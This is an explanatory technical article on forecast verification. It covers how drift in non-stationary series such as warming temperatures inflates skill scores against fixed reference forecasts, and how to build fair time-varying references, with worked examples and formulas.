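# Time-varying reference forecasts for skill scores in non-stationary series

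## What a skill score measures and how drift distorts it

A skill score compares the accuracy of a forecasting method with that of a simple reference forecast over the same set of outcomes. Meteorologists use skill scores heavily, and climate scientists, hydrologists and epidemiologists use them too. The reference forecast, also called a "baseline" or "benchmark", takes almost no effort to produce. It might be the average for the time of year or a repeat of the latest observation.

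The comparison matters because raw accuracy depends on how hard the quantity is to forecast. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, the online guide of an international working group on forecast evaluation, points out that weather forecasts may be more accurate because the weather is easier to predict. Where the weather hardly changes, a forecaster makes small errors whatever the method. Dividing the forecast's error by that of a simple reference forecast corrects for this.

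A fixed reference distorts a skill score when the series drifts. For example, if the reference is the average of the years 1981 to 2010, a warming climate leaves it further behind the data each year, so beating it gets easier even if the model gets no better. Many evaluators therefore use a time-varying reference, which follows a fixed rule but takes new values as the season, the trend or the recent data change.

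### The formula and the errors that go into it

The skill score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{average error of the model}}{\text{average error of the reference}}$$

A model that makes no errors scores 1, and a model whose average error equals the reference's scores 0. A worse model scores below 0, with no lower limit. A score of S = −3, for example, means four times the error of the reference. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, an online lesson on verification, gives an example in which the reference is off by 2 degrees on average and the skill score is 0.25. The model's average error is a quarter smaller, or 1.5 degrees. If the score is negative, according to the lesson, one might as well use the reference.

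The glossary of the American Meteorological Society gives a more general version, which divides the model's gain over the reference by the gain of a perfect forecast over the reference. A perfect forecast has an error of 0, so for error measures this version reduces to the one above. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) multiplies S by 100 to give a percentage. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) maps its skill measure to the range from 0 to 1, where a model that ties with climatology gets 0.5. Because conventions differ, it helps to check which value marks a tie before interpreting a published score.

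The fraction can use any error measure for which zero is perfect. For forecasts of a single number, the usual choice is the squared error, (forecast − outcome)², and its average over all forecasts is the mean squared error. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 6 degrees counts as much as nine misses of 2 degrees. JWGFVR gives an example of ten daily temperature forecasts with a mean squared error of 10. Forecasting 14 °C every day, which the guide assumes is the local average, would have given a mean squared error of 50.8 on those ten days. The skill score is then 1 − 10/50.8, or 0.80.

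For the probability of an event the counterpart is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. For forecasts that spread probability over every possible value, evaluators use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

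$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less, and the second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome y. The CRPS is small when the forecast puts most of its probability close to y. It has the same units as the variable, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast gives a single value with complete certainty.

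### Issue times, target times and hindcasts

The issue time is when a forecaster makes the forecast, the target time is the time it is about, and the lead time is the interval between them. In an example from the Centre for Humanitarian Data, a rainfall forecast for June issued in April has a lead time of two months. Lead time matters for the reference as much as for the model, since today's temperature is a decent guess for tomorrow's but a poor one for next month's.

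The two standard references are climatology and persistence. Climatology forecasts the historical average, or the whole historical distribution, for that place and time of year. Persistence forecasts that the latest observed value will continue. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2022), in *Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections*, note that weather forecasters often compare their forecasts with persistence and climate forecasters with climatology. Which reference has the smaller error depends on the series and the lead time.

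The evaluation period is the stretch of data used to score the forecasts. It should be separate from the training period, the data used to fit the model, so a year used for one is unavailable for the other. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes this trade-off for a machine-learning system that forecasts several weeks ahead. The system's developers wanted a long evaluation period for reliable scores, but they also wanted to train on recent years because climate change has shifted the distribution of the data. They settled on withholding 2007 to 2011 for evaluation.

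Real forecasts accumulate slowly, so most climate evaluations use hindcasts, which are forecasts made today for a past date as if the outcome were unknown. Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson (2013), in *Three recommendations for evaluating climate predictions*, use a typical set: a climate model starts at the end of every year from 1960 to 2000 and runs ten years ahead each time, which gives 41 starting points. Evaluations need many forecasts because a single forecast has no meaningful skill score. Skill, as Risbey and colleagues stress, belongs to a forecast system over many repeated trials.

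### How a series can drift

A series is stationary if its values come from the same distribution at every time. *Evaluation of time series models under non-stationarity* (2017), which sets out how to compare climate models, notes that few real series are stationary. Different kinds of non-stationarity affect a reference forecast in different ways.

The seasonal cycle is the most familiar example. An ice-cream seller who forecasts every day's sales from the all-year average will be far too high in January and far too low in July, and any method that accounts for the time of year will easily do better. *WeatherBench* (2020), a collection of data and scores for comparing weather models, reports errors for both kinds of forecast. For air temperature near the ground, the all-year climatology has a root mean square error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 6.07 degrees, and a climatology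 with a separate average for each week has 3.19. Scoring the weekly version against the all-year version with squared errors gives a high skill score of 1 − (3.19/6.07)², or 0.72, even though the weekly version uses no information about the current weather.

A trend is a slow movement in one direction, such as the warming of a region. In *Influence of Trends on Weeks 3-4 Temperature Prediction*, Cheng, Albers and colleagues found that temperatures in the contiguous United States in 2011–2020 were mostly above the 1981–2010 average. They scored forecasts for 2017 to 2022 against that fixed 30-year climatology and against a 20-year climatology that slides forward with the forecasts, and concluded that the fixed one could inflate skill. *Influence of trends on subseasonal temperature prediction skill* (2022) examines the mechanism using artificial pairs of forecasts and outcomes with a controlled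 trend. Skill increased with the share of variation the trend explained, even when the forecasts had the trend partly wrong. The same inflation appeared in the operational extended-range forecasts of the European weather centre ECMWF, most strongly in the tropics.

Trends can inflate even measures that use no reference forecast, such as correlation. Fricker and colleagues correlated their hindcasts of global temperature with the observations and got 0.43 for 1962–1981, 0.75 for 1982–2002 and 0.76 for the two periods together, higher than in either half. Part of the reason is that a hindcast tends to resemble the observations it started from. Over a long warming period, that resemblance alone produces a correlation with later observations, even if the model cannot predict anything.

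When a household buys an electric car, its electricity use may undergo a sudden level shift, for example from 10 to 18 kilowatt-hours a day. A reference forecast equal to last year's average then misses by 8 kilowatt-hours every day until someone updates it, while persistence misses by 8 only on the first day.

The spread of a series can change while its average stays the same. For example, a commute might average 30 minutes and usually differ from that by 2 minutes either way, until roadworks increase the usual difference to 10 minutes. A constant forecast of 30 minutes is still right on average, but its mean squared error rises from 4 to 100. If a traffic app is wrong by 3 minutes every day throughout, its skill score against the constant forecast is 1 − 9/4 = −1.25 before the roadworks and 1 − 9/100 = 0.91 during them, even though the app is exactly as accurate as before. In practice,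 different kinds of drift occur together, and Risbey and colleagues expect greenhouse warming both to move the distribution of a climate variable and to change its shape.

### One model, two scores

A very small series shows how much two valid skill scores for the same model can differ. The values are 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 in the training period and 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 in the evaluation period. The model's forecasts are always 2 too low. One candidate reference forecasts the training mean, 12, at every step. The other is one-step persistence, which repeats the previous observation.

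| Observed | Training mean | One-step persistence | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| 17 | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| 18 | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| 19 | 12 | 18 | 17 |
| **Mean squared error** | **27** | **1** | **4** |

Against the training mean the model's skill is 1 − 4/27 = 0.85. Against persistence it is 1 − 4/1 = −3.

Both scores are correct. The model's errors are the same in each, and only the denominator differs. The 0.85 means that the model's squared error is 85% lower than that of always forecasting the training-period average, so the model is very useful to someone who has only that average. The −3 means that the model's squared error is four times that of copying the previous value, so anyone who can see the previous value is better off copying it than using the model.

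The model's skill of 0.85 is high mostly because the series has drifted away from the training mean. The evaluation values average 17, which is 5 above that mean, and this gap accounts for 5² = 25 of the reference's mean squared error of 27. The other 2 come from the variation of the values around 17. If the series kept climbing to 24 and the model were still wrong by 2 at each step, the training mean's error would grow to 64.5 and the model's skill would rise to 0.94, while its skill against persistence would stay at −3. The model's forecasts in the table are also the observed series two steps late, so a program that only copied the value from two steps earlier would score the same 0.85.

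The size of these scores also depends on the error measure. With absolute instead of squared errors, they are 0.60 and −1. The conclusions stay the same, but an absolute-error score from one evaluation is not directly comparable with a squared-error score from another.

In real evaluations too, whether a model shows skill can depend on the reference. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests AI models on forecasts about simulated worlds, including the course of an epidemic. In the runs without vaccination, 19 of 24 models beat a climatological reference. With the same forecasts of the same epidemics, only 7 beat a forecast from the standard SIR equations, which track how many people are susceptible, infectious or recovered.

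### Two demands on a reference that changes

Moving the reference along with the data removes the skill that a forecast gains just by following the drift, but we still have to choose which moving reference to use. Any candidate must meet two requirements.

The reference forecast, which scores 0, should be one that a sensible person could make without special knowledge. The training mean in the table fails this test, because nobody watching that series climb would keep forecasting 12. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reports general agreement that the most accurate naive method should be the reference. He also finds that a weighted mix of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either alone, and so leads to lower skill scores. There must be some limit to choosing references for accuracy, though. The SIR forecast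 uses a working theory of how epidemics spread, so it seems closer to a rival model than to "no skill".

The reference forecast must also have been possible to issue. In the example, a constant forecast of 17 has a mean squared error of only 2, which gives the model a skill of −1, but nobody could have known before the evaluation period that its values would average 17. In *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021) make this distinction for corrected hindcasts of El Niño. They call a hindcast "unfair" if it uses any observation from after the forecast starts, because a real forecast never has one. By the same test, a reference is fair if it uses only data available at the issue time. Otherwise it involves leakage, the use of data that did not yet exist.

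Even persistence can fail the test. The skill score of −3 assumes that the previous value is known when the forecast is issued. If forecasts must be issued two steps ahead, the latest observation available for forecasting the target value 15 is 13. Persistence is then wrong by 2 every time, as the model is, so the model's skill is 0.

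## Deciding what the reference is allowed to know

A model gets no credit for information that the reference forecast already uses. If the reference uses the time of year, for example, a model gets no credit for forecasting that July will be warmer than January. An evaluator therefore has to decide first what information the reference should use, and that depends on who will use the score. Risbey and colleagues justify climatology as a reference on the grounds that people usually know the range of climate where they live, so a forecast should narrow that range for them.

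Evaluators often skip this decision. Pappenberger, Ramos and colleagues (2015), in *How do I know if my forecasts are better?*, surveyed 120 papers on probabilistic river forecasting. Climatology was the reference in 31% of them, persistence in 8%, and a simpler model or an existing system in 14%. Nearly all the rest compared methods with each other or judged the forecasts by eye. Most evaluations that used a reference used only one, which the evaluators had picked arbitrarily.

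### Six levels of free knowledge

| Free knowledge | Reference forecast | Question | Who might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run mean | The same average every day | Does the model follow the ups and downs at all? | A modeller making a first check |
| Season | The average for the time of year | Can the model predict how this year will differ from a normal one? | A farmer choosing a planting date |
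| Trend | A seasonal average that moves with the climate | Is the model better than expecting a year like recent ones? | An energy company already used to milder winters |
| Latest value | Persistence | Can the model predict a change? | A flood warden who can see the river gauge |
| Main driver | Rainfall times the share that usually reaches the river | Is a complicated river model worth its cost? | A water agency paying for the model |
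| Existing system | The forecasts already in use | Is it worth switching? | The forecasting centre that would have to switch |

Many hydrologists use the long-run mean as their reference by default, because their standard score, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), measures squared-error skill relative to the river's mean flow. This reference can be easy to beat. *Setting the Bar* (2026) shows that simple rainfall-runoff models can reach an NSE of 0.8 or higher before anyone has fitted them to the river, particularly in humid or snow-dominated catchments. Some of these untuned models would therefore pass a fixed threshold of 0.7.

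To beat a seasonal reference, a model of a snow-fed river has to predict how a particular April differs from the usual one. A trend reference also includes the recent drift, so the model gets no credit for predicting it. Forecasters at the US Climate Prediction Center use a very simple version called Optimal Climate Normals, which forecasts the average of the last ten years.

Persistence gets worse as the lead time grows, so a reference further down the table is not always harder to beat. Pappenberger and colleagues recommend persistence for short-range river forecasts and climatology for seasonal ones. When it is unclear which is harder to beat, an evaluator can use both. *Skilful probabilistic medium-range precipitation and temperature forecasts over Vietnam* does this for lead times of up to ten days.

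Rainfall is the main driver of river flow. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls on a catchment where 40% of the rain usually ends up in the river. The simplest driver-based reference forecasts 4 mm of flow. A slightly better one, with two adjustable numbers, delays the 4 mm and spreads it over several days, for example 1 mm a day from the second day to the fifth. *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty* (Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues, 2026) compared the US National Water Model with 17 references, some of this kind and some simpler, in about 4,900 river basins. The comparison pointed to considerable limits on the model's performance in about a third of the basins where it had been fitted, and in about half of those where its settings had been carried over from other basins. Some of these basins had respectable scores, so the scores alone would not have revealed the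 problem.

Gründemann and colleagues simulated past flows from observed rainfall. A forecaster does not know tomorrow's rainfall, so a driver-based reference needs a simple assumption about it. In *Selecting reference streamflow forecasts to demonstrate the performance of NWP-forced streamflow forecasts*, Bennett, Robertson and colleagues ran a river model with zero rainfall and with rainfall drawn from past years. Both versions account for the water already in the catchment, so any skill beyond them comes from the rainfall forecast.

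Pappenberger and colleagues tested 23 references for the European Flood Awareness System and found that the hardest to beat was a river model run on the assumption that the latest rainfall and temperature would continue. The system's forecasts easily beat long-term averages of flow, which it was using as its reference at the time. The test probably favoured that model run, because the "observed" flows in most of the comparison came from the same river model, run with observed weather, so the model's own errors hardly counted.

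A forecasting centre can compare a new system with an existing one to see whether it is an improvement, but the comparison can mislead if the existing system is poor. If that system does worse than the historical average, a model that only repeats the average will beat it. *Data-driven Seasonal Climate Predictions via Variational Inference and Transformers* (2025) avoids this by counting added value only where the new model beats both ECMWF's seasonal system and climatology. However, the climatology covers 1981 to 2000 and the evaluation period is 2001 to 2021, so some of the temperature skill against climatology may only reflect warming.

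### A change of regime

The same forecast can show good skill or none, depending on what the reference is allowed to know. Suppose the daily chance of rain in a town is 0.2 throughout the first half of a record and 0.8 throughout the second, and that it rains on exactly those shares of days. A forecaster gives a 20% chance every day in the first half and 80% every day in the second. Within each half, the forecaster cannot tell wet days from dry ones.

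In the first half, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 on the 20% of days when it rains and 0.04 on the others, which averages 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. In the second half, the forecast probability and the frequency of rain are both 80%, and the average is again 0.16. It rained on half the days in the whole record, and a reference that gives a 50% chance every day scores 0.25 whether or not it rains. The forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36 against this pooled frequency and 0 against a reference that changes from 20% to 80% at the midpoint.

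If everyone in the town could see that the rainy season had arrived, the score of 0.36 is credit for common knowledge, but if only the forecaster saw the change coming, it reflects something useful. In that case, a reference that switches on the right day is unreasonable, because nobody else could have issued it. Pappenberger and colleagues, citing Hamill and Juras, warn that differences in skill may come from the reference alone.

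The pooled frequency of 0.5 is not a fair reference either, because it uses the whole record. Someone with only the record up to the change would have estimated a frequency of 0.2. A constant forecast of 20% scores 0.16 in the first half and 0.52 in the second, an average of 0.34, and the forecaster's skill relative to that forecast is 0.53. A fair fixed reference can therefore inflate a model's skill score even more than one calculated with hindsight.

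### Trends in temperature forecasts

A warming trend has the same effect as the change of regime, but gradually. This is why skill rose with the trend in the artificial forecasts of *Influence of trends on subseasonal temperature prediction skill*. At subseasonal range, roughly two weeks to two months ahead, little skill comes from the current weather, and the trend can easily make up much of the total.

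The mechanism is easy to derive for squared errors. Let r be the share of the temperature variance over the evaluation period that the trend explains. The reference is the average over the period, so its mean squared error is the whole variance. A forecaster who follows the trend exactly, and has no other information, removes the share r, so the skill is r. If the forecaster's trend is b times as steep as the real one, and centred on the same average, the skill becomes

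$$S = r\left[1 - (1-b)^2\right]$$

With r = 0.3, a forecast with the correct trend has a skill of 0.30. If its trend is half or one and a half times as steep as the real one, the skill is 0.225. The skill stays positive until the forecast warms twice as fast as the world. This is why the artificial forecasts still had inflated skill when their trends were partly wrong.

The problem is especially important for categorical forecasts, which give the chances that a week will be, for example, below, near or above normal. As *Influence of trends on subseasonal temperature prediction skill* points out, these forecasts rely on the assumption of a stationary climate twice. The reference gives each category an equal chance, and the boundaries between the categories come from the same past period. If temperatures follow a bell curve and the climate has since warmed by half a standard deviation, the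 chance of an "above normal" week is 53% instead of 33%. A forecaster who gives a 53% chance every week then has a Brier skill of 0.13 for that category without predicting anything about a particular week.

The evaluator can correct this by keeping the old boundaries and raising the reference's chance of "above normal" to 53%, or by moving the boundaries so that each category again has a one-third chance. Either way the skill falls to 0, but moving the boundaries changes the forecast from the chance that a week will be warm by past standards to the chance that it will be warm by today's. The chance by past standards may interest someone whose building was designed for the old climate.

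Some evaluators instead remove the trend from the data. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) compare an AI model with ECMWF's system on weekly forecasts in five categories. For temperature, they fit a straight line separately to each system's forecasts and to the observations, and subtract it "so that the warming trend does not count as skill". Their model then scored 0.043 in the sixth week and ECMWF's scored 0.031, both only slightly better than a reference that gives every category a 20% chance. They left the trends in air pressure and rainfall in their main results because those trends are relatively weak.

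Subtracting a system's own trend removes the penalty for a wrong trend as well as the credit for a right one. A model that warms too fast makes growing errors against a trend-following reference, but much of that error disappears when the evaluator subtracts the model's own trend.

Even a moving reference may leave some of the trend in the score. The average of the last 20 years describes the climate of about ten years ago. If a region warms by 0.3 °C per decade, the present climate is about 0.3 °C above that average, and a forecast that favors warm conditions still gains skill from the trend. Cheng and colleagues tested for this by scoring warm and cold events separately against a sliding 20-year climatology. The models did better on warm events, and the ten-year average of Optimal Climate Normals was not good at predicting cold ones. They attribute the skill on warm events mostly to the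 trend and the skill on cold events to real climate variability.

As Cheng and colleagues describe, developers can therefore either build the trend into a model, which gives the highest skill, or remove it, which loses some skill but may make the model better at telling cold weeks from warm ones.

### Skill from forcing and skill from initial conditions

In climate forecasting, the trend comes largely from forcing, which is outside influences such as greenhouse gases and aerosols. A climate forecast also starts from the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean, its initial conditions. Risbey and colleagues separate the skill that comes from each. Initial conditions narrow the range of likely outcomes for the first few years, while forcing shifts the whole range, usually without narrowing it. A farmer using a forecast with skill only from forcing can learn that the summers of the next decade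 will be warmer on average, but not which summers will be hot.

They illustrated the difference with a toy model of global temperature, in which each year's value depends on the two previous years plus random noise. They made 150 forecasts, each 20 years long, and used one run of the model as the truth. In some experiments they added warming of 0.02 °C a year to all runs, close to the real rate from 1970 to the early 2000s. They scored the forecasts by squared-error skill against climatology.

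| Starts from the observed state | Warming | Skill over the 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | About 0 throughout |
| Yes | No | Positive for about five years, then about 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 at first, then rising steadily |
| Yes | Yes | High at first, then falling, then slowly rising again |

In the last experiment, skill rises after the fifth year although the forecast errors stay about the same. It rises because the reference includes no warming and so falls another 0.02 °C behind every year. If the reference warmed at the same rate, the warming would cancel out of every difference and skill would be near 0 after about five years, as in the second experiment.

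Some of the warming also enters through the initial conditions. A forecast that starts today starts from a world that has already warmed, while a typical reference climatology covers the past three decades. Risbey and colleagues conclude that temperature forecasts made in the present decade will "invariably" have skill against such a climatology. They also caution that skill from the initial conditions is hard to separate from skill from forcing. How strongly the Earth responds to forcing depends on its current state, such as whether the Pacific is in a warm or a cool phase, so a forecast that starts from the right state may also predict the warming better. They expect this effect to be modest.

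### Credit for predicting the trend

A developer could object that a trend-following reference denies a model credit for getting the trend right, which models do not do automatically. *The representation of surface temperature trends in C3S seasonal forecast systems* (2025) describes seasonal forecasting systems that warm faster than the real world. In *Introducing Long-term Trends into Sub-seasonal Temperature Forecasts through Trend-aware Post-processing*, Shao, Wang and colleagues add the trend to forecasts after they are made, which would be pointless if models always reproduced it. It seems unjust to give a score of 0 to a model that gets the warming right when others do not.

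A fair reference can only include a trend that past data already show. If a model had predicted global warming before it was visible in the observations, a reference calculated from those observations would not have contained the warming, and the model would have kept the credit. Similarly, if a trend speeds up, the reference lags behind, and a model that predicted the acceleration gains skill. The model loses credit only for continuing a trend that anyone could have continued from past data.

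A city deciding how much cooling its hospitals will need in 20 years cares about the total warming, so a model that predicts it correctly is useful even if a simple extrapolation would have done as well. For this purpose, skill against a fixed climatology is also informative. An exact identity connects this score to the skill against a time-varying reference, so an evaluator can report both.

Let E_f be the average error of a fixed reference, E_v that of a time-varying reference and E_m that of the model, all for the same forecasts and the same error measure. Then

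$$\frac{E_m}{E_f} = \frac{E_v}{E_f} \times \frac{E_m}{E_v}$$

because E_v cancels. Each ratio is one minus a skill score, so

$$1 - S_{\text{model vs fixed}} = \left(1 - S_{\text{varying vs fixed}}\right) \times \left(1 - S_{\text{model vs varying}}\right)$$

Suppose the errors are 4 for the fixed reference, 2 for the varying one and 1.5 for the model.

| Forecast | Average error | Skill against fixed | Skill against varying |
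|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Varying reference | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model | 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

The identity gives 0.375 = 0.5 × 0.75. Following the trend halves the error, and the model removes a quarter of what remains. The two skills, 0.5 and 0.25, do not add up to the total skill of 0.625 because the 0.25 applies only to the error left after following the trend. The reductions in error do add up to the total improvement of 2.5, with 2 from the varying reference and 0.5 from the model. In the rain example, the varying reference has a skill of 0.36 against the pooled frequency, and the forecaster adds nothing to it.

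The identity holds for any error measure whose average is not zero, including the Brier score and the CRPS. It can be extended to any number of levels, with one factor for each step from the long-run mean to the season, then to the trend and so on. It applies to average errors over one set of forecasts, and generally fails for skill scores that have already been averaged over several places.

The identity splits the improvement but does not show how the model achieved it. Suppose that half of the fixed reference's error of 4 comes from the trend and half from year-to-year variation. One model captures only the trend, and another captures only the variation. Both have an error of 2, so each has a skill of 0.5 against the fixed reference and 0 against the varying one. The second model is much more useful to someone who already knows the trend, since adding the trend to it would remove the remaining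 error. An evaluator who suspects such a case can correct the model's trend and score it again.

*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, uses the climate model with the median error as its main reference. Against this reference, a climatology with no warming scores between about −1.5 and −1.8 on surface temperature since 2015. A simple emulator, which calculates the warming from an energy-balance model fitted to observations up to 2014, scores between about 0.3 and 0.4.

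If −1.6 and 0.35 are taken as typical values and the median model's error is set to 1, the climatology's error is 2.6 and the emulator's is 0.65. The median model's skill against the emulator is then −0.54, although its skill against the no-warming climatology is an impressive-looking 0.62. The emulator's skill against the same climatology is 0.75. The identity gives 0.385 = 0.25 × 1.54, where the last factor is above 1 because the median model did worse than a simple calculation of the warming.

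Individual climate models score from −2.6 to 0.7 for global temperature, and three of the low scorers warmed too fast. The best model has a skill of about 0.54 against the emulator, so it predicted something beyond the simple warming. But that result rests on only eight yearly values, and *ClimateBench v2.0* cautions that a model can score better or worse by chance, depending on whether its natural ups and downs match the real ones.

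## Building the reference from past observations

After deciding what information the reference forecast may use, an evaluator needs a rule for turning past observations into a forecast. Most evaluators use one of eight rules. In the formulas, $y_t$ is the latest observation at the issue time $t$, and the target is $h$ steps ahead.

| Reference forecast | Rule | Formula | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
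| Expanding mean | Average everything observed so far | $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} y_i$ | A stable average under heavy noise |
| Trailing mean | Average the latest $w$ values | $\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} y_{t-i}$ | Slow drift |
| Exponentially weighted mean | Move the old average a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to each new value | $m_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)m_{t-1}$ | Drift that changes pace |
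| Calendar-day climatology | Average the same date in the last $K$ years | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{t+h-kP}$ | A strong seasonal cycle |
| Fitted trend | Extend a line fitted to the latest $w$ values | $\bar{y}_w + \hat{b}\left(h+\frac{w-1}{2}\right)$ | A long, steady trend |
| Persistence | Repeat the latest value | $y_t$ | Short lead times |
| Damped persistence | Let the latest departure from normal fade | $c_{t+h} + \varphi^h (y_t - c_t)$ | Departures that die away over weeks or months |
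| Weighted mix | Weight the latest value by its correlation with the target | $r_h\, y_t + (1-r_h)\,\bar{y}$ | Middling lead times |

Here $P$ is the number of steps in a year, $\bar{y}_w$ and $\hat{b}$ are the mean and fitted slope of the latest $w$ values, $c_t$ is the climatology for date $t$, $\varphi$ is a number between 0 and 1, $r_h$ is the correlation between values $h$ steps apart, and $\bar{y}$ is the historical mean. All eight formulas use only observations up to the issue time, so the references are fair as long as the evaluator also chooses $w$, $\alpha$ and the other settings from earlier data.

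A ten-year calendar-day climatology for 15 July contains only ten values, so evaluators often add the neighbouring days. Taking 8 to 22 July gives 150 values, although they carry less information than 150 independent values would, because hot spells last several days. A wider span of days reduces sampling noise further but begins to blur the seasonal cycle. *Estimating daily climatological normals in a changing climate* describes a more elaborate method, which fits smooth curves on the assumption that the local response to climate change is smooth over time.

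### Noise and lag

Averaging more values removes more noise, but it also includes older values. To see both effects, suppose each value in the series is a linear trend $a + bt$ plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance $s^2$.

The $w$ values in a trailing mean are on average $(w-1)/2$ steps old at the issue time, and the target is another $h$ steps ahead. The trend therefore leaves the mean behind the target by $b\left(h + \frac{w-1}{2}\right)$ on average. The outcome's own noise adds $s^2$ to the mean squared error, and the noise left in the average adds $s^2/w$. Together,

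$$E = s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{w}\right) + b^2\left(h+\frac{w-1}{2}\right)^2$$

Persistence is the case $w = 1$. A fixed mean is the case where the window stays in place, so $h$ grows as the targets move later in time.

The next table uses $b = 0.1$, $s = 1$ and $h = 1$, so the trend takes ten steps to move the series by one standard deviation of the noise. A forecaster who knows the trend exactly still cannot predict the noise, so their error is 1.00. The last column gives that forecaster's skill.

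| Reference forecast | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total | Skill of a forecast that knows the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean of 30 values, ten steps after its end | 1.03 | 6.00 | 7.04 | 0.86 |
| Trailing mean of 30 | 1.03 | 2.40 | 3.44 | 0.71 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.50 |
| Trailing mean of 10 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.29 |
| Trailing mean of 6 | 1.17 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 0.22 |
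| Line fitted to 30 values | 1.14 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.12 |

The same forecast scores from 0.86 to 0.12 depending on the reference, and most of the difference comes from lag. A trailing mean has a constant lag, while the lag of an expanding mean grows by half a step with each new observation. Ten steps after the fixed mean's window ends, an expanding mean covers 40 values and has an error of 5.23, which is lower than the fixed mean's 7.04 but still rising.

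An exponentially weighted mean gives a value $k$ steps old the weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. The average age of its values is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, and its noise variance is $s^2\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. If $\alpha = 2/(w+1)$, these equal $(w-1)/2$ and $s^2/w$, the same as for a trailing mean of $w$ values, so the two means have exactly the same error under a linear trend. For example, a window of 6 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.29. The two means respond differently to a sudden shift.

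### Choosing the window length

The best window is the one at which lengthening it any further would add more lag than it removes noise. Setting the derivative of $E$ with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w^2\left(h + \frac{w-1}{2}\right) = \frac{s^2}{b^2}$$

In the example, the solution is about 5.5. When the lead time is short, $w$ is close to the cube root of $2s^2/b^2$, so if the trend is eight times weaker, the window should be only four times longer. The exact length rarely matters much. In the example, any window from 4 to 8 values gives an error between 1.29 and 1.33.

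In practice, evaluators have to estimate the formula's $b$ and $s$ or find a good window by trial. Trial is risky if it uses the data to be scored. *State-space modeling of intra-seasonal persistence in daily climate indices* (2018) tunes both a trailing mean and an exponentially weighted mean on the same winters it uses to report their correlations, and warns that those correlations are probably too high. Kruse-Becher, in *Adaptive now- and forecasting of global temperatures under smooth structural changes*, avoids this problem by choosing the weights again each year from the data available by then.

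### Extending a fitted line

A fitted line has no systematic lag if the trend really is linear, but its slope contains an error. With $w$ values, the variance of the estimated slope is $12s^2/\left(w(w^2-1)\right)$. The forecast extends the line from the middle of the window, over a distance of $L = h + (w-1)/2$ steps, so the error is

$$E_{\text{line}} = s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{w}\right) + \frac{12\,s^2}{w(w^2-1)}\,L^2$$

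This is the formula for the trailing mean with the variance of the estimated slope in place of $b^2$. A line therefore has a lower mean squared error than a mean over the same window exactly when the true slope is larger in magnitude than the standard error of its estimate. With 30 values, the standard error is 0.021 per step, below the true slope of 0.1, and the mean squared error is 1.14 for the line and 3.44 for the mean. With 10 values, the standard error rises to 0.110, and the mean squared error is 1.47 for the line and 1.40 for the mean.

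A compromise is to add only part of the fitted trend. With the same 10 values, adding half the trend to the mean gives an error of 1.27, lower than the error from the full line, the plain mean or the best trailing mean of any length. Proietti and Giovannelli (2025), in *On the Estimation of Climate Normals and Anomalies*, estimate normal sea surface temperature this way. They correct the usual average for a trend, then shrink the correction by the amount that minimises the expected squared error. That amount depends on the unknown slope, so shrinking the trend gives the evaluator one more setting to estimate.

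The choice of starting point for a trend line can matter more than the noise. In the US, for example, the winters of 1976/77 and 1977/78 were unusually warm in the west and very cold in the east. Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues (2007) explain in *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends* that lines starting in those years tend to overestimate the warming in the east and underestimate it in the west. Lines that start much earlier include decades with little warming and so underestimate the recent rate.

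One alternative is a "hinge", which is flat from 1940 to 1975 and follows a straight line after that. The data from the 35 flat years constrain the value at which the slope starts. In 2,500 simulated series for each setting, the hinge had a smaller error than a straight line fitted to 30 years of data at every lead time from 0 to 10 years.

A hindcast for the 1980s that is scored against a reference with a hinge at 1975 has to beat a reference that uses later knowledge, even if the evaluator fits the slope only to data from before each issue time. Someone forecasting the winter of 1980 did not know that the climate had started to warm in 1975. Even the forecasters who first used the method placed the hinge at 1966 in their calculations for the winter of 1999/2000, a year that Livezey and colleagues later judged too early for the hinge.

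### Thirty-year climate normals

A climate normal is the official average for a place and time of year, and many evaluators use it as their climatology. The World Meteorological Organization defines it as the mean over the latest 30-year period ending in a year divisible by 10, such as 1991–2020. The 30-year length was largely a matter of convenience. Proietti and Giovannelli quote the organization's explanation that only 30 years of data were available when it first made the recommendation.

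A normal of this kind is a trailing mean that is held fixed for a decade. In the example above, holding it fixed raises its error from 3.44 one step after the window ends to 7.04 ten steps after. Proietti and Giovannelli also object that fixing the period creates artificial jumps in the normals, and that computers can easily recalculate a running average every year.

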